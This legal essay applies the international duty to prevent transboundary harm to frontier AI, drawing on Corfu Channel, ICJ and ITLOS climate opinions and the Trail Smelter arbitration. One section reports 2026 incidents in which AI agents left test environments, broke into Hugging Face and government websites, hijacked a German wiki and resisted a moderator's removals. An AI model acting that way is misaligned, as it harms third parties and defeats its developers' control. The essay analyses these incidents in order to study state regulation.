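The Corfu Channel case depended on whether Albania knew about mines in its waters, which it denied. On 22 October 1946 four British warships sailed north from Corfu through a channel that the British navy had cleared of mines in 1944 and checked again early in 1945. Off the Bay of Saranda, in Albanian waters, the destroyer *Saumarez* hit a mine, and the destroyer *Volage* hit another while towing her. Britain reported 44 dead and 42 injured. Three weeks later British minesweepers cut 22 moored mines in the same stretch of water, and the International Court of Justice, in *The Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949), found that they had been laid recently.

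Britain alleged that Albania had laid the mines itself, but barely argued this, since Albania had no navy. It also alleged that two Yugoslav ships had laid them with Albania's connivance. A former Yugoslav naval officer testified that he had seen crews loading mines at the port of Sibenik, but the Court thought this fell short of the certainty that so grave a charge requires. Britain's remaining argument was that nobody could have mined the channel without Albania's knowledge.

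The Court held that a state does not necessarily know, and is not necessarily expected to know, of every unlawful act on its territory. The presence of the mines therefore neither proved that Albania knew about them nor shifted the burden of proof to Albania. But a government cannot answer a victim's enquiry merely by saying that it did not know, and it may have to explain what use it made of its means of finding out. Because a victim can seldom collect direct evidence on territory that another state controls exclusively, the Court let Britain rely on circumstantial evidence, provided that the inferences left no room for reasonable doubt.

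Some of the evidence concerned Albania's behaviour. Its coastal guns had fired in the direction of two British cruisers in May 1946, its government insisted that foreign ships ask permission to pass, and its look-outs had orders to report every movement in the channel. After the British swept the mines, Albania complained to the United Nations about the sweep but did not protest against the minelaying, although an unauthorised minefield would have seriously violated its sovereignty. Unlike Greece, Albania did not set up an inquiry into the explosions.

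The Court also considered whether Albanian look-outs would have seen the minelaying. The nearest mine lay 500 metres from the shore, and naval experts estimated that the minelayers would have needed two to two and a half hours. The Court sent experts to Saranda, where they had a small motor ship sail past without lights on a moonless night in January 1949. Observers at St George's Monastery, where Albania had kept a look-out post, saw it clearly and heard its engine from 1,800 metres away. The experts reported that coastguards who kept a normal watch must have noticed the minelaying. The Court concluded that Albania had known about it.

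That knowledge gave Albania a duty to warn ships. The Court accepted that if the minelayers had laid the mines on the last possible night, Albania might not have had time to alert all shipping. But a look-out post reported the British squadron at about one o'clock, nearly two hours before the first explosion, and the Albanian authorities did nothing. The judges held Albania responsible by eleven votes to five, according to the Court's summary, *Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949).

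The Corfu Channel judgment gives only limited support for holding a state responsible for what it should have known, though lawyers often cite it for that. The Court used the words "ought to have known" when explaining why control of territory is not enough, and it found that Albania had actual knowledge. Better authority is the ICJ's 2007 Bosnian Genocide judgment, where the Court held that the duty to prevent genocide arises when a state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk. However, the Court was interpreting one treaty and said it did not intend to lay down a general rule about duties to prevent.

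The Court's way of proving knowledge applies quite well to AI. If a government buys frontier models for its army and has its own experts test them, an affected state can infer a good deal about what that government knows. The inference is much weaker against a government that has never examined the models, which gives governments a reason to avoid examining them.

### A duty to look

The 2001 articles remove part of that incentive. The International Law Commission treats risk objectively, so an activity is risky if a properly informed observer saw or ought to have seen the danger, even if the people in charge did not. A state must also take appropriate, continuing measures to find out which activities on its territory carry such a risk. However, it does not bear the risk of unforeseeable consequences, and the mere fact that harm occurred does not show that anyone could have foreseen it. Kreuzer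 (2024), in *The Harm Prevention Rule in Cyberspace*, takes a similar middle position on hacking, rejecting any presumption that a state knows what happens on its networks but accepting a duty to have known.

Okwori (2026), in *The Obligation Within the Obligation*, argues that the duty of diligence should include monitoring networks and infrastructure, because monitoring is the most important step towards preventing cyber harm. The argument is attractive because a duty that depends on knowledge achieves little if a state may choose not to acquire any. But the 2021 UN experts' report expressly imposes no duty to monitor all activity on a state's networks, and governments that regard diligence in cyberspace as binding do not necessarily want one either. One national position in the Cyber Policy Portal's collection accepts that diligence has a preventive element but ties it to an identifiable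 risk of which the state is aware. Okwori acknowledges the implications for privacy and for states with little capacity but leaves them outside the argument. Both are substantial, and the privacy problem arises because a duty to watch all traffic would give a government a legal pretext for reading everybody's messages.

The two sides are closer on AI than they appear. The experts rejected a duty to monitor *all* digital activity in a country, but a government can keep track of frontier developers by monitoring a few companies. It can do much of this by requiring test results and accident reports, without reading private messages. The duty to identify risky activities, so far as it is customary law, already points towards this kind of monitoring, and one can accept it for AI developers without accepting Okwori's position on networks in general.

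A government can know early about the risks of published models. Perrigo reports the common view that open models are three to six months behind the best closed ones. If that is right, testing today's closed models shows roughly what anyone will be able to download in half a year, and a government that has done those tests can hardly call the later harm unforeseeable.

### Seriousness

The Commission's threshold combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. Article 2 of the 2001 articles covers a high probability of significant harm, a low probability of disastrous harm, and the spectrum in between. It excludes activities with only a very low probability of causing harm that is significant but no worse.

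The duty would cover a hypothetical factory with an even chance of poisoning a neighbour's river this year, because the harm is likely. It would also cover a laboratory with a one in 10,000 chance each year of starting an epidemic that kills a million people abroad, because the harm would be so great. Multiplying probability by magnitude gives the laboratory an expected toll of 100 deaths a year. The Commission refers only to a "combined effect" and does not prescribe multiplication, so a court could give the epidemic more weight than that figure suggests.

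The Commission also sets no minimum probability for a disaster, so the objective test of risk has to keep the duty from covering almost any activity that could conceivably lead to one. A properly informed observer would dismiss many conceivable disasters, but probably not an AI catastrophe. Even if Sundar Pichai's estimate of a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic harm from AI is a thousand times too high, the chance is still one in 10,000. A company that uses a small model to sort invoices poses no comparable danger, so the threshold does not cover the whole software industry.

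Lesser harms trigger the duty only if their effect is "significant", which the Commission regards as more a matter of fact than of law. Kreuzer would count cumulative harm in cyberspace, which may matter for AI agents. A thousand small intrusions can harm a country as much as one large one, even if each victim suffers little.

### AI agents in other people's systems

In 2026 several American developers admitted that their AI agents had entered outside systems without authorisation. Some of the victims were abroad.

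The first of these cases to become public involved Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and tools and is based in New York, with a large office in Paris. In July, OpenAI models left a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Perrigo reports that OpenAI's staff had not directed this and did not notice it for several days. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* calls it the most severe activity of this kind the company has found from its models, and attributes it mainly to a research model used only internally.

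An earlier episode came to light only afterwards. On 4 September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026) that a swarm of OpenAI agents had turned a German programming wiki into a bulletin board for other agents. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*, counts more than 15,000 edits in May and June and dates their discovery to late August. Townsend (2026), in *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website*, gives up to 18,000 edits over three months and says the agents resisted a moderator's attempts to remove their posts.

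Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its Claude models had accessed three companies' systems during tests, and on 9 September it reported a fourth incident. News of a similar case at Meta, involving one company, came out on 5 August. Google also confirmed that its models had entered real companies' systems during tests, and in September The Indian Express put the number of companies at three. These cases fall under the no-harm rule only if the victims, or the systems the models entered, were outside the United States.

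The Australian case is the clearest one between a private developer and a foreign government. In late September it emerged that an OpenAI agent had hacked an Australian government website without instructions or authorisation. OpenAI called this "misaligned model activity". An engineer's blog post, *KI-Agenten hacken Regierungswebsite* (Aleinikov, 2026), reports that the Australian prime minister confirmed the case and that the agents had hacked three sites in all.

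Public reactions from governments were muted. The FBI declined to comment on the Hugging Face incident, according to *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026). Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that EU rules may not cover the model OpenAI blames. Australia would have a basis for going further. In a 2020 statement collected in *Due diligence*, a page run by the NATO-linked cyber defence centre CCDCOE, it said that a state with sovereignty over activities on its territory "necessarily shoulders corresponding responsibilities" to ensure that they do not harm other states. Under the Corfu Channel reasoning, Australia could at least ask Washington what happened and what American officials had done to find out.

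The damage was mostly modest. Thousands of unwanted posts are a nuisance to the people who run a small wiki, but they would probably not count as a real detrimental effect on German industry or property. An intrusion into a government site is more serious, though how much more depends on what the agent did there.

The incidents matter more as evidence of what a government can now foresee. In the spring of 2026 the United States could still have argued that no AI agent was known to have escaped from a test and attacked a stranger. Safety researchers had warned of this, but a government can discount a warning more easily than an actual incident. By August the argument was much harder to make. The International Bar Association's *AI accountability* grouped the OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta cases together, and two weeks later, on 26 August, OpenAI published its findings in *The Hugging Face incident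 and the road ahead* (2026). A properly informed observer would now expect that highly capable agents may escape during tests and enter systems in other countries. If the Australian intrusion happened after these disclosures, it was foreseeable, whereas the German one may not have been.

OpenAI knew of the problem before the public did. According to Constantin, OpenAI's report shows that it saw models escaping from their test environment in late May, well before the Hugging Face break-in, and let the evaluation continue. OpenAI's knowledge is not the American government's knowledge, and a government can hardly have known of an intrusion that the company itself missed for days. But if the law had required developers to report escapes from test environments, officials could have learned of the problem in May. To show that the United States should have known, an affected state would argue that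 it was reasonable to expect such a reporting rule by then, and most of the dispute would be about that point.

The duty of prevention requires only that a kind of harm was foreseeable, so it can apply even when AI behaviour is too opaque to predict in detail. A regulator does not have to predict which website an agent will enter. International Law Blog (2026) notes that in cyber operations it may be extremely difficult to tell whether a system's harmful effects were intended, foreseeable or accidental, but this difficulty is greatest for anyone who must reconstruct an intention. *To Make AI Rules, Policymakers Must Resist the Influence of ‘Radical Intentionalists’* (Salvaggio, 2026) criticises the industry's habit of explaining model behaviour through the model's intentions. If that criticism is correct, it does not help the developer's state, because the cause would then lie in human decisions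 about testing, which a government can regulate.

The incidents also show that a government cannot look only at product launches, because the model chiefly responsible for the worst incident had no outside customers. They do not show that a pandemic or a grid collapse caused by AI is foreseeable, since a state's knowledge of one danger does not prove knowledge of another. The case that those harms are foreseeable rests on other evidence, such as the developers' own warnings and tests of what models can help people do.

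### The company's act and the state's omission

None of this makes OpenAI's conduct the conduct of the United States. International law attributes to a state the conduct of its own organs and of others acting on its instructions or under its direction or control. A private company testing its own models ordinarily fits neither description.

The state answers for its own failure to act, as Switzerland did over the Sandoz spill. Schmid and Erceiş (2023), in *The Attribution of Omissions*, compare governments' statements on international law in cyberspace and conclude that attributing such a failure to a state is far more straightforward than states seem to realise. A legislature that passes no law on dangerous tests, or a regulator that never asks for the results, is already an organ of the state. In the Tehran Hostages case of 1980, the ICJ held Iran responsible for failing to protect the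 American embassy from militants when it knew of the danger and had the means to act.

A government also cannot defend itself by arguing that its domestic law gave it no power over the company. Britain made a similar argument in the *Alabama* arbitration, and the tribunal faulted it for overlooking a neutral state's obligation to amend its laws when they were insufficient. The company may have done nothing that international law prohibits. The Commission states explicitly that a state can fail in its duty of prevention without the activity becoming unlawful.

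The legal question changes if the government runs the agent itself. Tsvetelina van Benthem raises this case in *Two nodes of interaction* (2026), on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*. She imagines a state that uses an AI model to defend itself against external threats. The model mounts an operation that interferes with another state's sovereignty, without its deployers' knowledge. The operation is the state's own, and van Benthem asks whether a breach of the obligation to respect sovereignty requires intent or some other mental element. For this question, she assumes that the obligation exists, which some lawyers dispute, and that a state can breach it by infringing another state's territorial integrity or interfering with its governmental functions.

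The answer also affects private agents, because the Corfu Channel wording protects states against acts contrary to their rights. If an accidental intrusion infringes none of Australia's rights, Australia would have to rely on the duty of prevention and show a risk of significant harm. The same would be true of a state that a foreign government's defensive agent had entered by mistake. That state might lose on sovereignty because the intrusion was unintended, but still have a claim that the other government deployed the agent carelessly.

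## How much care the duty demands as risk rises

Under the International Law Commission's commentary on Article 3 of the 2001 articles, a government that should have foreseen a danger must take care in proportion to the degree of risk in the particular case. Ultrahazardous activities, where an accident may be unlikely but could be disastrous, need much stricter rules, and the government must enforce them much more vigorously. The size of the operation, its location and the materials it uses also affect how much care is required.

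The principle that care must rise with risk is older than environmental law. In the *Alabama* arbitration, Britain measured due diligence partly by the care governments ordinarily take in domestic affairs. The arbitrators held instead that a neutral government must act "in exact proportion to the risks" to which its failure would expose the warring states. A government that argued it need only supervise frontier AI as closely as other software would be repeating Britain's argument.

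The fullest early account of how care rises with risk comes from deep-sea mining. In ITLOS's *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), the tribunal's seabed chamber considered what a state owes when it sponsors a company working on the ocean floor beyond national waters. It called due diligence a "variable concept" (paragraph 117). Measures that are careful enough today may be inadequate once science or technology advances, and riskier activities demand more care. Prospecting for minerals is generally less risky than exploring a deposit, which is less risky than mining it. Different minerals may also call for different standards.

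The chamber also explained how the minimum can rise without a new treaty. The rules for one type of mineral deposit required companies to use the best available technology, while later rules for another type required "best environmental practices". The chamber inferred that states had become convinced that the higher standard was needed in general, and it interpreted the older rules accordingly.

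The chamber's method suits AI better than a single industry-wide standard. In the same month, a company may run a small translation model, train a frontier model, test an agent with live internet access and publish a model's weights. These activities carry different dangers, so a government may be diligent about one and careless about another.

### Three courts on climate change

Three international courts have recently required more than ordinary care, all in advisory opinions on climate change.

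ITLOS (2024) described the standard of diligence for greenhouse gas pollution of the sea as "stringent", because the risks of serious and irreversible harm are high (paragraphs 241 and 243). Where the pollution affects other states, the standard can be "even more stringent" (paragraphs 256 and 258). The tribunal was answering a question from the Commission of Small Island States on Climate Change and International Law about the law of the sea convention, so it made no separate finding on customary law. But it observed that the convention's rule on cross-border pollution closely resembles "the well-established principle of harm prevention" (paragraph 246).

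If that last step applied generally, all the AI harm at issue here would fall under the higher standard, because its victims are abroad. But the tribunal was interpreting a convention that has separate paragraphs on pollution in general and pollution that crosses borders. It gave little explanation beyond "the nature of transboundary pollution", so its reasoning offers little support for a general rule.

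In an opinion requested by Chile and Colombia, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights (2025) used the term "enhanced due diligence", which Verfassungsblog's *Enhanced Due Diligence* (2025) describes as a new legal standard for climate action. Under paragraphs 224 and 233 of the opinion, the care required varies with the risk, the vulnerability of the people exposed and the state of scientific and technological knowledge. The Court listed nine elements, including thorough risk assessment, continuing checks on whether measures work, and supervision of companies' own diligence.

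The Inter-American Court accepted in 2017 that there is a customary duty to prevent environmental damage, but the enhanced standard comes from human rights law. Celorio (2025), in *Advisory Opinion 32/25 on the Climate Emergency and Human Rights*, notes that the Court for the first time called the climate emergency a threat to human dignity. This explains why the standard takes vulnerability into account. Applied to AI, the standard would require more care against a pathogen that would reach countries with few hospitals than against one that rich countries could contain.

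The International Court of Justice told the UN General Assembly on 23 July 2025 that the customary duty to prevent significant environmental harm applies to the climate (United Nations, *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice*, 2025, paragraphs 132 to 139). The Court held that the standard of diligence there is "stringent" (paragraph 138). It also said that, in any case the duty covers, the conduct required becomes more demanding as the possible harm becomes more probable and more serious (paragraph 275).

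Of the three courts, only the ICJ held that customary law itself requires heightened care. The other two were applying the law of the sea convention and the American Convention on Human Rights. The United States has joined neither treaty, so the ICJ's reasoning is the useful one for arguing that the United States owes heightened care.

The ICJ's standard of care for climate change does not automatically transfer to AI. The court was willing to set a general standard for all states because the risk to the climate is "indisputably established" (paragraph 137). It relied on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. The risk of an AI catastrophe is not indisputably established, so a government could argue that AI calls for ordinary care until the evidence is comparable.

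If the argument were right, ultrahazardous activities would need no special care until experts agreed that an accident was likely, but the Commission singled them out for stricter care without any such condition. Paragraph 275 does not require consensus either. Consensus does affect how widely strict care applies, since the ICJ held that well-recognised evidence of highly probable harm makes the standard more demanding "for all States" (paragraph 283). Without consensus, a court would probably require heightened care for particular AI dangers, and from the states best placed to deal with them, before it applied a stringent standard to AI in general.

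### An objective test

Both ITLOS and the ICJ said that diligence is judged objectively. ITLOS said that the measures a state must take are not "whatever measures States deem necessary" (paragraph 206) and that an obligation of conduct does not depend largely on the state's discretion (paragraph 257). The ICJ used similar language about whether a risk exists and how each element of diligence applies (paragraph 300).

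Several governments told the ICJ that they were free to decide the content of their national climate plans under the Paris Agreement. The Court replied that their discretion was limited and that each had to do its utmost.

Under an objective test, the judge asks what a reasonable government would have done with the same knowledge and means. A government therefore cannot defend itself by showing that it sincerely believed it had balanced safety and innovation correctly. The answer can still differ between states, because the ICJ also requires an assessment of each state's circumstances (paragraph 137).

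The judge weighs the likelihood and gravity of the harm, urgency, precaution and the technology available to deal with the risk, as well as the science, international standards and the state's capabilities.

### The best available science

On climate change, the courts could easily choose which scientific evidence to rely on. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights relied mainly on the IPCC's reports because they are representative and methodologically rigorous, and because states widely recognise those qualities.

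The nearest AI equivalent to the IPCC's reports is the *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and published in January 2025 and February 2026. Around a hundred experts contribute, and about thirty governments, the UN, the EU and the OECD have nominated advisers. The report is broad and careful, but it has less official standing than the IPCC's work because its writers have the final say over its content, whereas governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line. The UN General Assembly created a forty-member scientific panel on AI in August 2025. When the Assembly voted to appoint the members in February 2026, the United States and Paraguay voted against.

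The United States could therefore deny that either body represents agreed science, but that would not help it much, because the duty to consult the science does not depend on a panel. Paragraph 283 of the United Nations text requires states to "actively pursue" the information they need to assess the probability and seriousness of harm. Few governments could find out more than the United States, which has a testing centre in its Commerce Department and jurisdiction over most of the leading developers.

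The evidence is also stronger for some dangers than for others. According to the 2026 edition of Bengio's report, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The intrusions by AI agents in 2026 are direct evidence of another danger. The evidence for a permanent loss of human control consists of arguments and laboratory experiments, and experts disagree widely about it. A court that follows the science would demand more care against the first two dangers than against loss of control, even though loss of control would be worse.

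ITLOS called the role of science crucial but held that states must weigh it together with the other factors (paragraph 212).

### Precaution inside diligence

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden's argument depends on precaution being a general principle of international law, which is hard to prove. It is easier to argue that precaution is part of due diligence. The ITLOS seabed chamber saw only a trend towards a customary rule of precaution, but it held that precaution is "an integral part" of due diligence (paragraph 131). A state is not diligent if it disregards a risk for which the evidence is insufficient but there are plausible indications. The ICJ adopted this reasoning in 2025 (paragraph 294). Anyone who can show that the duty of prevention covers an AI harm can therefore invoke precaution without proving a second rule.

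The drawback of treating precaution as part of due diligence is that it cannot extend the duty to harms the duty does not already cover. The precautionary principle is also modest, since its usual wording, from the 1992 Rio Declaration, covers only "cost-effective measures". A government could not use that wording to justify every restriction on AI, but it would have trouble justifying a refusal to take cheap steps.

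In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. It had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need them, but it could not rule that out. OpenAI did much the same in July 2025 with ChatGPT Agent, and said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Both companies took these precautions while competing hard for customers, so a government can hardly call it unreasonable to ask the same of other developers.

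### International rules and standards

Both binding and non-binding rules can inform the standard of care. The ICJ counted decisions by the parties to climate treaties and "recommended technical norms and practices" among these rules (paragraph 287). For AI, the most detailed candidate is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025. Signatories that develop the most capable models agree to assess severe risks, protect their models from theft and report serious incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

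The code is a regional instrument that the United States has not accepted, so an affected state could not treat a departure from it as a breach in itself. But it could point out that the leading American developers already follow the code in Europe, and ask why the American government requires less of them at home. The government might have a good reason. For instance, it might show that its own tests catch the same dangers with less paperwork.

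Meeting a standard is not a complete defence. ITLOS held that complying with the Paris Agreement is not enough to satisfy the law of the sea convention, though it counted the agreement's 1.5 °C goal among the relevant factors (paragraph 223). The ICJ gave compliance slightly more weight, finding that full compliance with the climate treaties in good faith "suggests" that a state substantially meets its customary duties (paragraph 314). A state outside those treaties can also meet its customary duties by co-operating in an equivalent way. If it does not, it has the full burden of showing that its policies satisfy customary law (paragraph 315).

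No AI treaty has comparable membership, so the burden does not yet shift in this way. If many states concluded one, and a court extended the reasoning to AI, states that stayed out would not be bound by the treaty but would have to do more to justify their conduct.

### Safeguards that already exist

Available technology may be the factor with the most immediate consequences. The ICJ expects states to use readily available technology that can address a risk, although its cost may be crucial in deciding what is reasonable (paragraph 286). A government has to "put in place a national system" of laws, procedures and enforcement (paragraph 281) that makes companies use AI safeguards, but it does not have to operate the safeguards itself.

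The clearest example is the power to halt a model. A developer can withdraw a model that runs only on servers it controls, as OpenAI began to do in April 2025 with a GPT-4o update that flattered users excessively, within days of releasing it. Since August 2026 the European Commission has also had the legal power to make a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model that breaches EU rules. A state that hosts frontier developers but has no legal means of stopping a dangerous model lacks a power that is plainly available.

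Containment is less reliable, but its simplest form, testing a model on computers with no route to the internet, uses old technology. The intrusions of 2026 show how easily companies get this wrong. Stopping the OpenAI test that continued after models had begun to escape required no scientific advance. An agent cut off from the internet behaves less as it would in real use, though, so the test may miss weaknesses that matter later. A diligent regulator might therefore accept a connected test if staff watched it closely and could end it at once.

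Filters that block dangerous requests and answers are also available. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) reports a test of 10,000 artificially generated attempts to get forbidden information from a model. The filters cut the success rate from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. They also needed about 24 per cent more computing power and made the model refuse slightly more harmless requests. Real attackers are more inventive than a fixed test set, so the 4.4 per cent rate is unlikely to hold in practice. Still, a government would struggle to argue that such filters are experimental or that a frontier developer could not afford them.

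A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Researchers have since drafted versions for AI. In the simplest, the developer uses tests to show that the model cannot do the dangerous thing, so no safeguard is necessary. Once a model can do it, the developer must argue that its safeguards will hold against determined users or against the model itself, and the evidence for that is much thinner.

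A state can thus require a developer to write a safety case, but it cannot yet expect the case to prove much for the strongest models. The requirement is still useful because it forces the developer to state its assumptions, which shows a regulator what to check.

Most of these safeguards no longer work once a model's weights are published, so for open models the state has to exercise care mainly over the decision to publish.

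The list will grow as knowledge improves. If a developer demonstrates a better way to detect a model that deceives its testers, other developers' governments cannot treat the old method as sufficient indefinitely. Following the reasoning about seabed mining, the ICJ held that new scientific or technological knowledge can make the standard more demanding (paragraph 284).

### What a poorer state owes

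States differ greatly in knowledge, money and administration, and the law allows for this. ITLOS expects a state with greater capabilities to do more, and a state with fewer to do whatever it can (paragraph 241). The ICJ went further, finding that if a state cannot get or properly act on the relevant science, its failure to take preventive measures may not be a lack of diligence (paragraph 283). But limited means cannot excuse undue delay or exempt a state from the duty altogether (paragraph 292).

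The care expected of a state depends on its capability in the relevant field. The seabed chamber called the division between developed and developing states "broad and imprecise" and looked to a state's scientific knowledge and technical capability (paragraph 162). A rich country that has bought many AI chips may have hardly anyone who can evaluate a model, but this would not excuse it for long because it can hire evaluators.

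The International Law Commission expects every government, however poor, to exercise some vigilance over hazardous activities. Suppose a foreign company trains a frontier model at a data centre in a low-income country. The country has no testing institute, and nobody could reasonably expect it to build one before granting a building permit. It can still ask for the test results the company has already given to regulators elsewhere, require a named contact who will answer in an emergency, make the permit conditional on the right to cut off the servers, and ask a better-equipped government for help.

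The ITLOS seabed chamber worried that if poor countries had lighter duties, mining firms from rich countries would set up subsidiaries there to obtain looser regulation, and it warned against sponsoring states "of convenience" (paragraph 159). It held that all sponsoring states have the same general responsibilities. That conclusion rested on the wording of the law of the sea convention, which did not provide for preferential treatment on this point. It therefore does not override the climate opinions, which allow for differences in states' capacity.

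The danger applies to AI because a company can rent computing power in a country where it employs hardly anyone. The better answer under the duty of prevention is probably to look at the other states involved. The country where engineers planned the training run is still a state of origin wherever the servers are, and its own capabilities determine how much care it owes.

### How far the factors go

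A judge can use the factors to rank many kinds of conduct. A government that requires tests for biological risks and checks the results has done more than one that requires tests and files the results unread, and both have done more than one that requires nothing. The judge can rank them without estimating the probability of a pandemic, because the danger is the same in all three cases.

They also establish a minimum for a wealthy state that hosts frontier developers. It should know who is training the most capable models and make companies report escapes from tests. It should have the legal power to stop a test or withdraw a model, and use it when a warning comes. It should require the protections that leading companies already use against biological misuse. The details are open to dispute, but a government that had done none of this by late 2026 could not cite scientific uncertainty as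 an excuse, since the dangers were public and the measures already existed.

California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, comes close to the minimum but misses part of it. It requires large developers to report critical safety incidents, but loss of control over a model counts as one only if it causes death or bodily injury. If an escaped agent breaks into a foreign website and injures nobody, the incident may not count unless the agent deceived its developer in a way that raised the risk of catastrophe.

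The ordering is incomplete, however. Suppose one country has excellent controls on biological misuse and none on escaped AI agents, while another has the reverse. To rank them, a judge would have to decide which danger is worse and by how much, but the factors do not include weights.

The rules also do not say when a government has done enough to reduce a risk. Article 3 refers to minimising risk, and the ICJ to using "all the means" at a state's disposal. Read literally, both would require a ban on frontier AI, since that is within a government's power and would reduce the risk most. The courts did not read the duty that way even for the climate. ITLOS held that the convention does not require greenhouse gas pollution to cease immediately (paragraph 199), and the ICJ referred elsewhere to means "reasonably available" (paragraph 135). The ICJ also held that sustainable development, the need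 to reconcile economic growth with protection of the environment, guides the duty (paragraph 147). The benefits of an activity therefore carry some weight, but the Court did not say how much harm abroad they may justify.

A developer with one layer of filters can nearly always add a second, delay the release by another month, or restrict access to customers it has vetted. Each step reduces the remaining risk at some cost. The EU code does not set a stopping point either, because its signatories set their own criteria for acceptable risk. If one government is satisfied when filters stop 95 per cent of known attacks and another insists on 99, the factors can show that the second is more careful. Whether the first was careful enough depends on what the extra four percentage points would have cost, how many people the remaining attacks might kill, and how much of that risk the state of origin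 may ask foreigners to bear.

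## How numbers entered the smelter, pulp mill and climate cases

The factors for diligence can show that one government was more careful than another, but not how much care is enough. Judges who faced that problem often had numbers to work with. The decisions lawyers cite most for the duty of prevention involved tons of sulphur per hour, milligrams of pollutant per litre of river water, and a rise of 1.5 °C in global temperature. If the judges could not have decided without such figures, the duty may be of little use for AI, where states have agreed on none.

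### The smelter at Trail

Trail is a town in British Columbia, in a gorge of the Columbia River about seven miles from the US border. According to the awards in *Trail smelter case* (1952), published in the United Nations' series of arbitral decisions (UNRIAA), a smelter opened there in 1896 and a Canadian company acquired it in 1906. The company added two 409-foot stacks in 1925 and 1927 and greatly increased its smelting of zinc and lead. By 1930 the plant was releasing about 10,000 tons of sulphur a month. Sulphur dioxide travelled down the valley into the State of Washington, where it damaged crops and forests.

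A farmer named J. H. Stroh made the first formal complaint in 1926. The company investigated, concluded that its fumes were doing damage, and paid several farmers. In 1928 residents formed an association whose members could not settle without its board's consent, and the payments ended around the same time. By then the US government had complained to Ottawa, and the two governments asked the International Joint Commission, a US–Canadian body for boundary questions, to investigate.

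The commission's report, *Injury to property in the State of Washington* (1931), put the damage up to the start of 1932 at $350,000. It also recommended that the company remove sulphur from its smoke until the fumes did no damage across the border. But it defined damage as whatever the two governments "may deem appreciable", and it exempted occasional damage caused by unusual weather from the duty to cut emissions. The United States rejected that definition and argued that it had grounds to complain as long as the fumes caused injury, whatever equipment the company had installed.

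The two governments therefore agreed on compensation for past damage but not on how much future harm was tolerable. In 1935 they signed a convention that left the question of future harm to a tribunal of one American, one Canadian and a Belgian chairman. Canada agreed to pay the $350,000. The tribunal would decide whether damage had continued since 1932, whether the smelter had to stop causing it, and how the smelter should operate. It was to apply American as well as international law and reach a solution "just to all parties concerned". Both governments promised to carry out its decisions, so Canada accepted outside control of the smelter in advance.

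In 1938 the tribunal awarded the United States $78,000 for damage up to October 1937, of which $16,000 was for timber and the rest for farms and other land. It refused to compensate for livestock, lost business or the cost of the American investigations, which the United States had claimed as damages for a violation of its sovereignty. The tribunal did not think it knew enough to set permanent operating rules, so it ordered a trial period until October 1940. It put two scientists in charge: Reginald Dean, whom the United States had nominated as an adviser, and Robert Swain, whom Canada had nominated.

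Their staff measured wind, temperature and gas with balloons, aircraft and automatic recorders on both sides of the border, while the smelter tried different ways of operating. They found that in summer the gas collected high above the valley overnight. Soon after sunrise, as the ground warmed, it came down at almost the same time in places miles apart. Recorders gave little or no warning of this, so the smelter had to cut its emissions before dawn. In winter the gas usually drifted along the valley and took two to eight hours to reach the town of Northport, which left time to react to a high reading closer to the plant.

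In its final decision, in March 1941, the tribunal held that a state may not use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state. This rule, for which the case is famous, applies only when the case is "of serious consequence" and "clear and convincing evidence" establishes the injury.

The tribunal knew of no earlier international decision on air pollution, so it relied on US Supreme Court decisions in disputes between American states. In one, the Court had refused to stop New Jersey's plan to discharge treated sewage into New York Bay because equally reliable experts disagreed about its effects. In another, Missouri failed to stop Illinois from polluting a tributary of the Mississippi, partly because Missouri was polluting the river in the same way. A government that complained of another country's lax control of AI while allowing the same conduct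 at home might lose for the same reason.

The tribunal also cited a Swiss case that is closer to AI because it concerned a danger rather than an injury. The canton of Solothurn had sued the canton of Aargau over a shooting range that endangered its territory. The Swiss Federal Court banned the shooting, then allowed it to resume once Aargau had completed planned improvements. Solothurn wanted all the danger removed, but the court thought that went too far, since only mountain valleys offered absolutely safe ranges. It held that ranges near the border needed no more precautions than ranges in the interior. The court used Aargau's treatment of its own residents as the measure and never estimated the probability that a stray bullet would kill somebody in Solothurn.

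That measure would be easy to apply to AI, since a judge could ask whether a government protects foreigners as well as it protects its own population. But a government that was careless with everybody would pass. The measure also fits badly with the *Alabama* arbitration, in which the arbitrators rejected Britain's attempt to use its ordinary domestic care as the standard.

### Tons per hour

The tribunal held Canada responsible under international law for the smelter's conduct without asking how careful Canada had been. McIntyre explains that it had little need to consider what diligence required, because the two governments had already settled the question of Canadian responsibility. The tribunal required the smelter to cause no damage for which an American court would award compensation in a suit between private individuals. This is an obligation of result, although lawyers now cite the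 case to support an obligation of conduct.

The numbers in *Trail Smelter Arbitration* were in the operating regime, whose tables set hourly limits on sulphur emissions. The limits ranged from zero to 11 tons, depending on the season, the time of day, the wind direction and the turbulence (how quickly the air was mixing). Between 3 a.m. and three hours after sunrise, with little turbulence and an unfavourable wind, the limit was zero. Between midnight and 3 a.m., with little turbulence but a favourable wind, the limit was six tons in the growing season, from April to September, and eight tons for the rest of the year.

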